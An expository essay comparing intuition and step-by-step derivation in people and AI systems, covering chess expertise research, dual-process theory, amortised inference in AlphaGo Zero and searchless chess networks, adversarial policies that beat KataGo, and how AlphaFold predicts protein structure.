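# Intuition and step-by-step derivation in advanced AI

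## What intuition and derivation are

Intuition is quick judgment, learned from experience, without steps the judge can state. Derivation is a chain of steps from premises to a conclusion, where each step follows a rule and anyone who knows the rules can check it. Psychologists and philosophers have long studied this contrast in people. It now comes up in artificial intelligence because some systems answer hard questions correctly without showing any derivation. The usual example is AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape without simulating how the protein folds.

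A chess problem can show both intuition and derivation. A white bishop is the only piece on the line between a white rook and the black king. White moves the bishop to a square where it attacks the king, and the rook now attacks the king too. A strong player sees at once that this is checkmate, while a beginner can work it out step by step. Two pieces are giving check, so capturing or blocking one leaves the other, and the king has to move. The beginner then checks the squares around the king one at a time and finds that each is occupied or under attack.

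Küchelmann, Velentzas and colleagues (2024), in *Expertise-dependent visuocognitive performance of chess players in mating tasks*, gave 58 players a problem of this kind and ten others, up to mate in six moves, on a real board, and tracked their eye movements. On the four easiest problems, players rated 1850 or higher (strong club players, not necessarily masters) took 13 seconds on average, which is longer than a glance, and got 97% right. Novices took 81 seconds and got 57% right. The strong players' eyes came to rest about 36 times per problem and the novices' about 257 times, though each look lasted roughly as long in both groups. The strong players clearly had to work on the three hardest problems, where they took 99 seconds and about 310 looks and solved 61%, compared with 3% for novices.

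The beginner's reasoning about the king is a derivation. Its premises are the position and the rules of chess, and someone who doubts the conclusion can go through the steps again. It makes no difference whether a person or a machine carries out the steps. The strictest form of derivation is a formal proof, written in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step.

But the beginner first had to think of moving the bishop, probably after trying moves that fail. This process of generating and comparing candidate solutions is called search, and the work it takes grows quickly. Küchelmann and colleagues cite an estimate of about 10⁴⁷ legal positions reachable from the start of a game, so a player needs some way other than exhaustive checking to choose which moves to consider.

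### Recognition, seeming and mathematical sense

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, thought that intuition relied on memory. A cue in the situation gives the expert access to stored information, and that information supplies the answer. "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition," Simon wrote in 1992. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, quotes and endorses the passage. On this view, a nurse recognises a sick infant in much the same way as a child recognises a dog.

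*Expertise and Intuition* (Gobet and Chassy, 2009) explains how chess players develop intuition. Over years of practice, a player learns a large number of pairs, each linking a pattern to an action. One pair might link a certain arrangement of pawns in front of the king to the idea of sacrificing a bishop. The player first finds the idea by slow problem solving and later retrieves it from memory. The retrieved move is often good in similar positions but may not be the best one in the current position. Simon and William Chase estimated that a master knows 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, and strong players need about a decade of serious play to learn them.

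*The Sciences of the Artificial* (Simon, 1996) describes the best-known evidence, an experiment by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot. He showed chess players a position from a real game for about five seconds and then asked them to rebuild it. Masters placed the 20 to 24 pieces almost without error, while weak players got hardly any right. When the same number of pieces were placed at random, the masters did only marginally better than the weak players. This is because masters remember relations between pieces that they have seen before, which are rare on a random board, and don't have photographic memories.

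The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a persistent critic of early AI, objected that a position contains many stored patterns, each suggesting its own move, and that Simon never explained how a player chooses among them. Dreyfus held that an expert takes in the position as an unanalysed whole. Gobet and Chassy propose a compromise in which small patterns grow, with practice, into larger frames that a player can fill in within a fraction of a second. A crowded board should be harder than a sparse one if experts assemble the position from parts, but not if they grasp it all at once.

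In *Intuition in chess*, Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues (2023) tested this on 63 players, from candidate masters to members of the world elite. Players saw each position for five seconds and judged it on a seven-step scale from a decisive advantage for Black to a decisive advantage for White. Their error was measured against a chess program's evaluation. The average error was 1.31 steps on sparse boards and 1.50 on crowded ones, which supports the idea that players assemble their judgment from parts. A player's chess rating accounted for 44% of the variation in error between players. The positions were spread evenly over the seven steps, so a player who answered "equal" every time would have been off by 1.71 steps on average. Candidate masters did slightly better than that, at 1.58 steps, and the world-class group did clearly better, at 1.17, though they were still more than a step off.

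Philosophers usually mean something else by "intuition". A typical example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuition* (2012) is the thought that a square can't have five sides. People don't infer this from evidence about squares; it simply seems true. Some philosophers, including David Lewis, hold that such intuitions are just opinions, and others that they are inclinations to believe. George Bealer and others argue that an intuition is a distinct conscious state, a "seeming". Their best argument is that the seeming can't be the belief, because a person who has worked out which premise of a paradox is false may still find that premise as compelling as before. Similarly, one line in the Müller-Lyer illusion still looks longer after the viewer has measured both. Timothy Williamson replies that he notices nothing in himself beyond an inclination to believe. The encyclopedia entry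 deliberately leaves out the hunches of nurses, firefighters and chess players, on the assumption that they are a different kind of thing. The choice of definition matters for machines because, unlike recognition, a conscious seeming requires that things seem some way to the machine.

Working mathematicians often talk about intuition, and their sense of it is closer to Simon's. D'Alessandro and Stevens, in *Mature Intuition and Mathematical Understanding*, define mature intuition as the capacity for "fast, fluent, reliable and insightful inference with respect to some subject matter". It often produces something weaker than belief, perhaps only a feeling that a statement is probable or that a method is worth trying. William Thurston spent years in the 1970s developing a feel for certain three-dimensional spaces, and then conjectured that all such spaces break up into pieces with a regular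 geometry. He proved a large class of cases within a few years, and Grigori Perelman gave the full proof in 2002 and 2003.

Untrained intuition in mathematics can be just as quick and quite wrong. D'Alessandro and Stevens describe a student teacher, Alexandria, who pictured a cap on a sphere growing from a point to a hemisphere and judged that each equal step in height adds more surface than the one before. The same way of looking had given the right answer for a cone. For the sphere a short derivation refutes it. Take a thin horizontal band on a sphere of radius R, at a level where the horizontal circle has radius r. If the band has height Δh, its sloping width is (R/r)Δh, since near the top the surface lies almost flat and a small drop covers a lot of it. The distance around the band is 2πr. Its area is therefore

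2πr × (R/r)Δh = 2πRΔh.

The r cancels, so equal steps in height add equal area. Alexandria noticed that the circles widen but missed that the surface steepens at exactly the rate needed to compensate.

### Two kinds of thinking, and when to trust the quick one

Psychologists often describe this contrast with dual-process theory, which divides thinking into two types. System 1 is automatic, involuntary and almost effortless: it covers reading anger in a face or hearing fatigue in a friend's voice. System 2 is deliberate and takes attention, as in multiplying 17 by 24. (Whether the division fits machines is a separate dispute.)

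Intuition and derivation give different answers to a puzzle that Shane Frederick studied. A bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much is the ball? Ten cents comes to mind at once, but derivation gives five cents. If the ball costs b, then b + (b + 1.00) = 1.10, so 2b = 0.10 and b = 0.05. According to Kahneman and Klein, about half of the students at top American universities got this wrong, as did about 90% at somewhat less selective ones. Those who did could all have done the algebra, but they didn't check their answer because ten cents felt right.

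In Kahneman's later version of the theory, System 1 answers first and System 2 steps in if that fails. Experts don't seem to work in that order. Klein studied fire commanders and found that they usually thought of a single plan, imagined carrying it out to see whether it would work, and changed or dropped it if it wouldn't. They repeatedly used recognition to come up with a plan and deliberation to test it. Chassy and colleagues think recognition and search are nearly always interleaved in chess too. Their own five-second experiment couldn't show this, but they point to earlier work, including a finding that stronger players search more than weaker ones even in games with five minutes per player.

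Kahneman, who spent his career documenting bad intuitions, and Klein, who documented good ones, spent several years trying to find out where they disagreed. They agreed that skilled intuition has two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, meaning signs with a stable relation to what happens next. The person must also have an adequate chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

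Firefighting and the care of newborns meet both conditions reasonably well. Picking individual stocks fails the regularity condition, since the price already reflects any public information that would predict it. Poker meets that condition even though any one bet can lose, because good bets pay off in the long run. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so his predictions came true because he was infecting the patients.

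Kahneman and Klein are firm that nothing in the experience of an intuition, including a feeling of certainty, distinguishes the good ones. An outsider deciding whether to trust a judgment should therefore look at the environment and the judge's training. This is useful for anyone assessing a machine, because they can inspect both without settling what, if anything, the machine experiences.

A study by Lewis Goldberg suggests how well a learned rule can use weak cues. He had 29 clinicians judge from personality-test profiles whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic, then fitted a simple statistical formula to each clinician's judgments. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. They had no extra knowledge, but unlike the clinicians, they gave the same answer to the same profile every time.

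### What a neural network does

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which also learn from examples. A network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its input is also numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. The calculation is divided into layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple rule to each sum, such as replacing negative values with zero. The output of one layer is the input of the next. Running an input through all the layers once to get an output is called a forward pass.

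At the start of training, the network's weights are random, so its answers are too. The training program feeds in an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the error, and makes those changes. It repeats this over a huge number of examples. Training produces the network's rule for telling cats from dogs, and that rule is spread across the weights rather than written down by anyone. The network's training distribution is the range of cases it learned from. Outside that range its accuracy may fall, much as a firefighter's judgment may fail in an unfamiliar kind of building.

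A language model is a network that works on text, cut into words or pieces of words called tokens. Each run of the network, called a forward pass, produces a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again, so in the ordinary design an answer of 200 tokens takes about 200 passes. Many models now produce intermediate text before the answer, called written reasoning or chain of thought. Later passes take this text as input and can build on the results in it.

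### Four properties under one word

Calling a judgment intuitive usually implies that it was fast, that it came without written steps, that the person making it has no access to the grounds for it, and that the ability to make it came from experience. All four are true when a chess master sees an easy mate, but in other cases some can be true without the others. For example, someone who multiplies 17 by 24 mentally writes nothing down but can say exactly how they got the answer.

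Lack of access is the easiest of the four to misread as a lack of grounds. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could spot a dangerous infection before the blood test turned positive, but at first couldn't explain how. Researchers interviewed them in detail about specific cases and compiled a list of the cues they had used. Some were new to the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. The nurses had good grounds for their judgments before they could state them, and those grounds could be taught to beginners.

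D'Alessandro and Stevens imagine the extreme case, an AI named Alpha that has a strong feeling about the answer to any mathematical question and is mostly right. The feelings come from a module that Alpha can't inspect, trained on a large body of mathematics. D'Alessandro and Stevens argue that Alpha understands some mathematics even though it holds no mathematical beliefs. That conclusion is debatable, but the example illustrates how an AI could be right without being able to say why.

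| | Speed | Written steps | Access to its own grounds | Origin of the ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | Instant | None | None, though its designers can state every step | Design |
| Chess master, easy mate | Seconds | None | Partial | Years of play |
| Image classifier (a network that labels pictures) | A fraction of a second | None | None | Training on labelled pictures |
| Language model with written reasoning | Seconds to hours | Yes | Uncertain, since the text may not match the computation | Training on text and problems |

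The calculator has three of the four properties, but nobody calls it intuitive. Its circuits carry out a fast, hidden derivation using rules an engineer built in. So when an answer arrives instantly and without explanation, we can't tell from the answer alone whether it came from recognition or rapid calculation.

The chess master's label is "partial" because a master who is asked why a position is mate can usually prove it, square by square, but may have worked out the proof only after being asked. In that case, the proof isn't a report of how the mate came to mind.

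The image classifier has all four properties and is the closest match to Simon's account, with weights in place of remembered patterns. The language model is harder to classify because it can work slowly and write out steps for anyone to check, as a derivation requires, but it produces each token in those steps with a learned forward pass. A chess player working through a hard problem similarly relies on recognition to choose which move to calculate next.

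## Answers learned in advance instead of worked out on the spot

A chess master recognises a good move within seconds after years of work on other positions. In machine learning, this exchange of earlier work for later speed is called amortised inference. "Inference" here means getting from the facts of a case to an answer. "Amortised" comes from accounting, where a firm spreads the cost of a machine over the years it uses it. A system that uses amortised inference does a lot of computation during training so that each later answer needs little. Of the precisely defined concepts, this is the closest to intuition in a machine, because it accounts for the speed, the absence of written steps and the origin in experience.

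An old problem in mechanics is to find the curve along which a particle slides fastest, without friction, from one point to a lower one off to the side. A computer can solve this by adjusting a trial curve until the travel time stops falling, but it has to start again for every new pair of points. In *Developing Artificial Mechanics Intuitions from Extremely Small Data*, Peng and Zhu (2025) trained a tiny network, with two layers of five units each, to produce the curve from the height difference between the points. The training program calculated the travel time along the network's own curve and changed the weights to shorten it, switching between height differences of 30, 50 and 70. It used no correct curves as examples. The trained network could then produce a curve for a new height difference without further optimisation.

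A network trained on a height of 30 alone stayed close to the exact solution only for heights from 26 to 37, and one trained on 50 alone did so only from 44 to 61. Training on these two heights and a third extended the range up to 100.

Whether training is worth its cost depends on how many questions will follow. Let T be the cost of training, C_search the cost of working out one answer by search, and C_pass the cost of one forward pass. After N questions, search has cost N × C_search and the network has cost T + N × C_pass. The two are equal at

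N* = T / (C_search − C_pass).

Suppose training a network takes 1,000,000 units of compute, each search takes 100, and each pass through the trained network takes 1. The break-even point is then N* = 1,000,000 / (100 − 1), or about 10,101 questions. Someone with only 500 questions should use search. For a million questions, the network would use 2 million units in total, including training, compared with 100 million for search.

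The formula is based on the assumptions that both kinds of answer are equally good and that later questions resemble those in training. Board games are a good place to check both, because researchers can run the same network with and without search and measure the difference.

### AlphaGo Zero

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, trying to surround territory. AlphaGo, a program by the AI company DeepMind, first learned by imitating human games, and in 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random weights and the rules of the game. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how AlphaGo Zero's network and search improve each other.

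The network takes the current position and its recent history as input and, in a single forward pass, produces a probability P for each possible move and an estimate v of who will win.

A tree search then improves on the proposal by simulating lines of play, 1,600 per move in the training games. At every position in a line, it follows the move with the highest value of Q + U. Q is the network's average evaluation of the positions reached through that move so far. U is proportional to P / (1 + N), where N is the number of times the search has already tried the move. The search therefore tries moves with a high P early, but favours them less with each visit unless they lead to good positions. When a line reaches a new position, the network evaluates it and the program updates the averages along the path. At the end, the program picks its move according to the visit counts, which usually favour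 much stronger moves than the network's first proposal.

Training closes the loop. The program plays both sides of a game and stores, for each position, the search's move probabilities π and the eventual winner z. It then adjusts the weights to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π log p,

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term shrinks as the estimate v approaches the real result. The second shrinks as the network's move probabilities p approach those of the search. The next games begin with the improved network, so the same number of simulations goes to better moves. DeepMind (2017) described the program as "its own teacher". This resembles Gobet and Chassy's account of how chess players turn slow problem solving into quick recall. (Programs that look for mathematical proofs also combine a network with search.)

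After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. Silver and colleagues then trained a larger network for 40 days and rated it on the Elo scale, where a player rated 200 points higher wins about 75% of the time. With five seconds of search per move, it reached 5,185. The network alone, always playing its most probable move, reached 3,055, only 89 points below the 2015 version of AlphaGo, which used search and beat the European champion. Training had therefore taught the network to play strongly without search, but search during play added another 2,130 points.

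AlphaGo Zero mastered ladders only late in training, which surprised Silver and colleagues. A ladder is a series of forced captures in Go that can cross the whole board, and human beginners learn to read one early. Ladders are easy to work out one forced move at a time but hard to recognise, because a single stone on the far side of the board can change the result.

Recent programs show the same gap. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a chess program that also learned by playing itself, on modest hardware. Its reported rating is 1,658 for the network alone and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move, which take under five seconds on a consumer graphics card. More search brings diminishing returns, and the last tenfold increase added only 137 points.

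### Chess without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested whether enough training could make search unnecessary in chess. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and ran Stockfish 16, the strongest chess program at the time, for 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning, from about 530 million positions. They then trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict these estimates. The largest had 270 million weights. To choose a move, the program runs the network once for each legal move and plays the one with the highest estimate, without examining the opponent's possible replies.

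This program earned a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess. It also found every move of the solution in 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. Memorisation can't explain these results, since only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training data and almost every game soon reaches a position outside that data.

The program did much worse against other programs. Its rating was 2299, compared with 2713 for Stockfish at the speed used for the training data. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the two groups of opponents may not be comparable, and that programs punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely than people do. Ruoss's team called its play against humans grandmaster level. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski avoid that label in *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) because online ratings run well above over-the-board ratings and nobody has tested these networks in long games.

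The program sometimes failed to finish games it was winning. The training data gave every forced mate a winning chance of 100%, so mate in three looked no better than mate in five. The program also had no record of its earlier moves, so it could keep switching between winning plans. Ruoss and colleagues therefore let Stockfish choose the move whenever the five best moves all scored above 99%. This means the player that earned the ratings had some help from search in positions it was already winning.

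It didn't save computation either. Stockfish's labels alone took 8,864 days of computing time. Labelling a position with about 30 legal moves took 1.5 seconds, so Stockfish could have chosen about 510 million moves in those 8,864 days. The network would have to play more moves than that to break even, because training and running it also took computation. Ruoss and colleagues wanted to find out whether a network could learn a search algorithm, and they say their models are impractically slow.

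Later networks need much less computation to run. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a network with 191 million weights on games that Leela Chess Zero had played against itself with search. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program built on AlphaGo Zero's principles.

| Player | Elo | Puzzles solved | Operations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest network, every legal move evaluated | 2299 | 94.2% | 427 billion |
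| Chessformer, one forward pass | 2374 | 93.5% | 7.6 billion |
| Chessformer, every legal move evaluated | 2466 | 97.2% | 152 billion |

One pass of the newer network plays better than the older one and uses less than 2% of the arithmetic. Monroe and colleagues credit a design that fits the geometry of the board, though their network also learned from a different teacher. Better training can also replace some search. *CHSM8* (2026) compares several recent chess networks. One gains about 310 points from its own search but takes about 30 times as long per move. Three others, using a single pass, matched its strength with search or beat it by up to 70 points.

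Engines with full search are still far stronger. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) cites April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela. These come from a different rating list, so they aren't directly comparable with those in the table.

A single pass starts to fail on longer forced mates. Miłosz and colleagues gave the one-pass Chessformer thousands of mates at each length, and it solved 99.9% of mates in one move, 98.8% in two, 92.6% in three, 77.2% in four and 58.0% in five. Longer mates offer more chances to go wrong, since every move has to preserve the mate, but the first move also seems to get harder to find. If the positions after the first move of a mate in five are about as hard as the mates in four, the network found that first move about 75% of the time (58.0 / 77.2). The same calculation gives 83% for mates in four and 94% for mates in three.

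In 71% of the network's failures on puzzles, the correct move was its second choice, so even a brief check of the top two moves might catch many of the errors. (Researchers have found signs of look-ahead inside Leela's networks, so a single pass may contain more than one step.)

Miłosz and colleagues also gave a copy of the network extra training on puzzles alone. Its puzzle score rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but its playing strength fell by about 258 points. A likely reason is that a puzzle always contains a winning move, while most positions in a real game don't.

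### Bongard, a model built for quick judgment

Unlike chess, most everyday decisions have no fixed rules and no excellent teacher like Stockfish. In *Bongard*, Ding, Jin and Ji (2026) describe a model of the same name that they built at the company AgentBull to make such decisions in one pass. They named it after a set of visual puzzles in which a hidden rule separates two groups of figures, and they call its ability "machine intuition". The model returns probabilities without an explanation.

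A user supplies some evidence, such as a contract or a web page, along with questions and the possible answers to each. The network's encoder processes the evidence once, representing each word using the text before and after it. The decoder then handles each question separately, using the encoder's output. A small final layer scores every possible answer, and the program converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Because the encoder processes the evidence only once, 32 questions about it take 221 milliseconds on one graphics processor, compared with 1.16 seconds if the user sends them separately.

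Ding and colleagues started from an existing Google model and trained about 7.1 billion weights. They first trained it on 27 million judgments, many with answers a program could verify. They then trained it to represent the same content similarly when the wording changed, which raised its accuracy on reworded questions from 75.7% to 85.9%. The last stage most resembles AlphaGo Zero. In 29 simulated environments, including games, business simulations and computer tasks, a program tried every legal action from a given state and recorded the outcomes, either by playing on or by calculating the exact result. The model learned to predict the probabilities of these outcomes, and its accuracy on a fixed set of questions from the environments rose from 50.6% to 64.8%.

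On DecisionBench, a public test with 23,900 decisions, Bongard got 78.05% right and came fourth of 61 systems. GPT-5.6 Luna, a general language model, got 69.9%. Bongard can also represent uncertainty. Ding and colleagues asked eight chat models to flip a fair coin 40 times each, and four of them output heads every time. Bongard gave each side a probability of 0.500.

The break-even point looks far better here than in Ruoss and colleagues' chess experiment. A million decisions cost about $4.40 with Bongard and $127 with GPT-6 Luna. Training took about 85 hours on a single processor. At an assumed price of $5 an hour, the training cost T would be $425 and the break-even point N* would be about 3.5 million decisions, which one processor can handle in about nine hours. This estimate excludes the cost of Google's original model, the training data and any failed experiments.

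Bongard's weaknesses are mostly on tasks that need step-by-step work. In the board game Othello, it won 24 of 32 games against a program that takes the largest immediate gain, but only 4 of 32 against one that also considers the opponent's reply. It did this poorly even though the game software gave it facts about each legal move, including the replies that move allowed. Bongard is also less reliable at checking worked answers than at other judgments, and it tends to accept wrong ones, which is a serious limit for any system meant to check derivations. Ding and colleagues haven't yet directly tested how well it predicts consequences in environments unlike those in its training.

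### How weak opponents beat superhuman Go programs

A high average score doesn't rule out severe errors on unusual cases, and the clearest evidence comes from Go. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned in much the same way as AlphaGo Zero and plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo, whose network it could query to predict KataGo's replies. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

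The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. The adversary won all 1,000 games against KataGo's network without search. When KataGo used 4,096 simulations per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best humans, the adversary still won 97% of games. When KataGo used 10 million simulations per move, which takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, the adversary won 72% of 50 games.

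The program that beats KataGo is not a good Go player, and human amateurs can beat it. But people can copy its method. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the program's game records and won more than 90% of his online games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

More search helped KataGo less than one might expect, probably because the search takes its evaluations from the network. If the network wrongly treats the ring as safe in most of the positions the search reaches, averaging more of those evaluations repeats the mistake until some line reaches the capture. In a typical loss, KataGo's predicted chance of winning stayed above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the ring was captured. Kahneman and Klein's warning that confidence is an unreliable sign of accuracy applies to this prediction too.

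KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The original adversary then lost all 50 games against one of the new networks at only 32 simulations per move. But after Wang and colleagues trained it further, it won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 simulations. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence over a longer period, along with two others, and trained new adversaries against each.

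| Defence | KataGo-style defender's simulations per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, network of December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same with newer attacks added, network of May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine alternating rounds of attack and defence, final adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine alternating rounds, adversary trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| A different type of network, a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

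The defences did make attacks harder. The adversary that won 81% of games at 512 simulations won only 4% at 4,096, but it had needed less than 5% of the computation spent on the defender. Another adversary won 91% of games at 512 simulations using a trick that involves no ring. In this trick, KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing.

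Tseng and colleagues used a vision transformer to test one explanation. KataGo's usual type of network processes the board in small neighbourhoods first and then combines them, and KataGo's developer had suggested that this might make it fail on large rings. A vision transformer doesn't have that restriction, but it lost too. The researchers think self-play is the more likely cause, because a program that only plays opponents like itself may develop bad habits that neither side exploits.

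If a network learns its answers in advance, it can handle a new position as long as the position resembles those in training. Chess networks handle new positions in almost every game because most of them are variations on familiar ones. To a person, a threatened ring of stones in Go looks like a small variation too. A novice can learn the defence from a short explanation, since counting the free points around a group works for any shape. The retrained Go networks learned to handle the rings they had practised on, but new adversaries beat them by changing a ring's size, its position or the stones inside it, differences that hardly matter to a human player.

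These failures are rare in ordinary play. After KataGo came out in 2019, many professionals and enthusiasts used it for practice and analysis, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited the weakness before they did. Its long record of excellent moves was good evidence of how it would play in ordinary games, but not against an opponent looking for its mistakes.

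## How AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape without simulating its folding

A chess or Go program can check a quick judgment by playing the position out, but checking a predicted protein shape requires a laboratory experiment that can take months or years. By 2021, researchers had worked out the structures of about 100,000 different proteins, while databases held the sequences of billions. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) explains how AlphaFold 2 predicts a typical structure in minutes.

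A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds. All have the same few backbone atoms, which link up to form the chain. They differ in the side chain, a group of atoms that sticks out from the backbone. Some side chains carry an electric charge, some repel water and some are bulky. Biochemists call each amino acid in a chain a residue and write the chain's sequence as a string of letters, one per residue. Stretches of the chain coil into helices or line up in sheets, which pack together into a compact structure. The protein's function depends on that structure. An enzyme, for example, needs a pocket that fits the molecule it acts on.

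The biochemist Christian Anfinsen found that a small protein that has lost its shape can regain it unaided, so its amino acid sequence must contain enough information to determine the structure. AlphaFold predicts the final structure from the sequence. It does not explain how the protein folds, which would also require knowing which parts form first, how long they take and where the chain can get stuck.

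### Why a protein can't try every shape

In 1969 the molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a chain can't find its shape by trying all the possibilities. Suppose a protein has 100 residues and each can take three positions relative to its neighbours. The number of possible shapes is

3¹⁰⁰ ≈ 5 × 10⁴⁷.

If the chain tried 10¹³ shapes per second, it would need

5 × 10⁴⁷ / 10¹³ = 5 × 10³⁴ seconds,

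or about 10²⁷ years. The universe is only about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old, yet many proteins fold within milliseconds. Levinthal's own estimate of the number of shapes was far higher, at 10³⁰⁰.

The calculation assumes that a partly correct shape is no help in finding the rest. Imagine a lock with 100 dials and three settings on each. If it gives no sign until all the dials are right, a thief may have to try all 5 × 10⁴⁷ combinations. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, 300 tries are enough. Proteins are somewhere in between. A half-formed helix is often already more stable than a loose chain, so the forces between atoms tend to push the chain towards its final shape. But the best position for one residue also depends on others, some of them far away along the chain. Levinthal's count therefore rules out exhaustive search, for a protein or a computer, but leaves room for faster methods.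 (Simplified versions of the problem are provably hard in the worst case, though natural proteins may not be worst cases.)

### Simulating the physics

A molecular dynamics program derives a protein's shape step by step. It starts with the position and velocity of every atom in the protein and the surrounding water. It then uses a set of formulas called a force field to calculate how strongly each atom's bonds, electric charge and neighbours push or pull it. The program uses Newton's second law to convert the force into an acceleration, moves every atom forward by a tiny step in time, and calculates the forces again. Each state follows from the previous one by a fixed rule, and the result includes the folding route as well as the final shape.

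A folding simulation has to advance in tiny steps because atoms vibrate so fast. A typical step is about two femtoseconds, or 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ seconds, so simulating one millisecond takes 5 × 10¹¹ steps. At 1,000 steps per second, a computer would need about 16 years. Simulations that include every atom first reached a millisecond in 2010. Folding@home, a project begun in 2000, spreads such work over volunteers' computers.

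Even a fast enough computer wouldn't guarantee the right answer. Force fields only approximate the real interactions between atoms, and a folded protein is usually only slightly more stable than an unfolded one. A small error in the forces can therefore make the wrong shape look best, even if the program calculates every step correctly. Jumper and colleagues cite both the computation required and the inaccuracy as reasons this approach struggled with even moderate-sized proteins. According to *Starting at Go*, a history of the field, by around 2010 researchers had begun turning to statistical methods inspired by biology, as it became clear that physics alone would not reach atomic accuracy without something like a quantum computer.

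### What related proteins reveal

The most useful statistics came from evolution. Many proteins in humans, mice and yeast descend from the same ancestral proteins. Mutations have made their sequences differ, but their structures have usually changed much less. A sequence alignment is a table that lines up the sequences of related proteins position by position. This invented example shows three positions from a longer alignment. K stands for lysine, which has a positive charge, and E for glutamate, which has a negative one. L, V and I are uncharged.

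| Species | Position 8 | Position 31 | Position 54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | K | E | L |
| Mouse | K | E | V |
| Chicken | E | K | L |
| Frog | E | K | I |
| Yeast | K | E | V |

The residues at positions 8 and 31 have opposite charges in every row. If they touch in the folded protein, these charges attract and help hold it together. A mutation that gives them the same charge makes the protein less stable, and a second mutation at the other position can restore its stability. Over millions of years, the two positions therefore tend to change together. Such paired changes can reveal that two residues touch even when they are far apart along the chain.

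Five sequences are too few to be sure. If the two positions varied independently, with K and E as common as they are in the table, the chance of opposite charges would be (0.6 × 0.6) + (0.4 × 0.4) = 0.52 in any one row and 0.52⁵, or about 4%, in all five. A chain of 100 residues contains 4,950 pairs, so an alignment this small could produce many false matches. With 30 independent rows, the chance for any one pair falls to about three in a billion.

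Real alignments are messier. Human and mouse sequences are alike partly because the two species have a recent common ancestor, so they aren't two independent observations. Also, if residue 8 touches 31 and 31 touches 60, then 8 and 60 may change together without touching.

AlphaFold 2 starts by searching databases for sequences related to the target protein's sequence. One of these databases, which the team built for this purpose, contains 2.2 billion sequences in 66 million families. Standard search programs align the related sequences and search for templates, which are known structures of similar proteins. AlphaFold uses a few templates when they exist.

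### How AlphaFold 2 builds a structure

The network turns the alignment into a table of numbers, with a row for each sequence and a column for each residue. A second table has an entry for every pair of residues, where the network accumulates information about their relative positions. The main part of the network, the Evoformer, consists of 48 blocks that each update both tables.

One update carries information from the alignment to the pair table. For each pair of residues, the network multiplies the numbers in one residue's alignment column by those in the other's, row by row, and adds up the results. If the numbers recorded only the letters, the totals for positions 8 and 31 in the example would be three for K with E, two for E with K, and zero for K with K or E with E. If the two positions varied independently, the expected totals would be about 1.8, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.2. AlphaFold uses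 learned features instead of letters, so training determines which combinations matter.

Other updates use triangles of residues to make the pair table more consistent. If residue A is 5 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) from B, and B is 6 ångströms from C, then A and C can be at most 11 ångströms apart. So when the Evoformer updates the entry for a pair, it uses the entries that link each of the two residues to a third. This makes the distance rule easy for the network to learn, but it doesn't force the entries, which aren't simple distances, to obey it.

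The pair table also affects how the network processes the alignment. The Evoformer uses attention, which updates each entry with a weighted average of others and calculates the weights from the data. The pair table helps set those weights when the Evoformer compares positions within a sequence. Earlier methods extracted the correlations only once, but in AlphaFold a possible contact found in an early block can change how later blocks process the mutations.

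The structure module then turns the pair table and the processed sequence into a shape. It represents each residue's backbone as a small rigid triangle with a position and an orientation. All the triangles start at the same point, facing the same way. The module repeatedly combines information across residues, using attention that accounts for their positions, and then shifts and turns each triangle. A small network predicts the side-chain angles, which determine the positions of the remaining atoms.

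The triangles don't have to stay joined while the structure module moves them. If they did, moving one part of the chain would drag the rest along, which would make local corrections difficult. The sequence of shapes inside the module is not a simulation of folding, because a real protein could never pass through them, least of all the first, in which every residue is in the same place.

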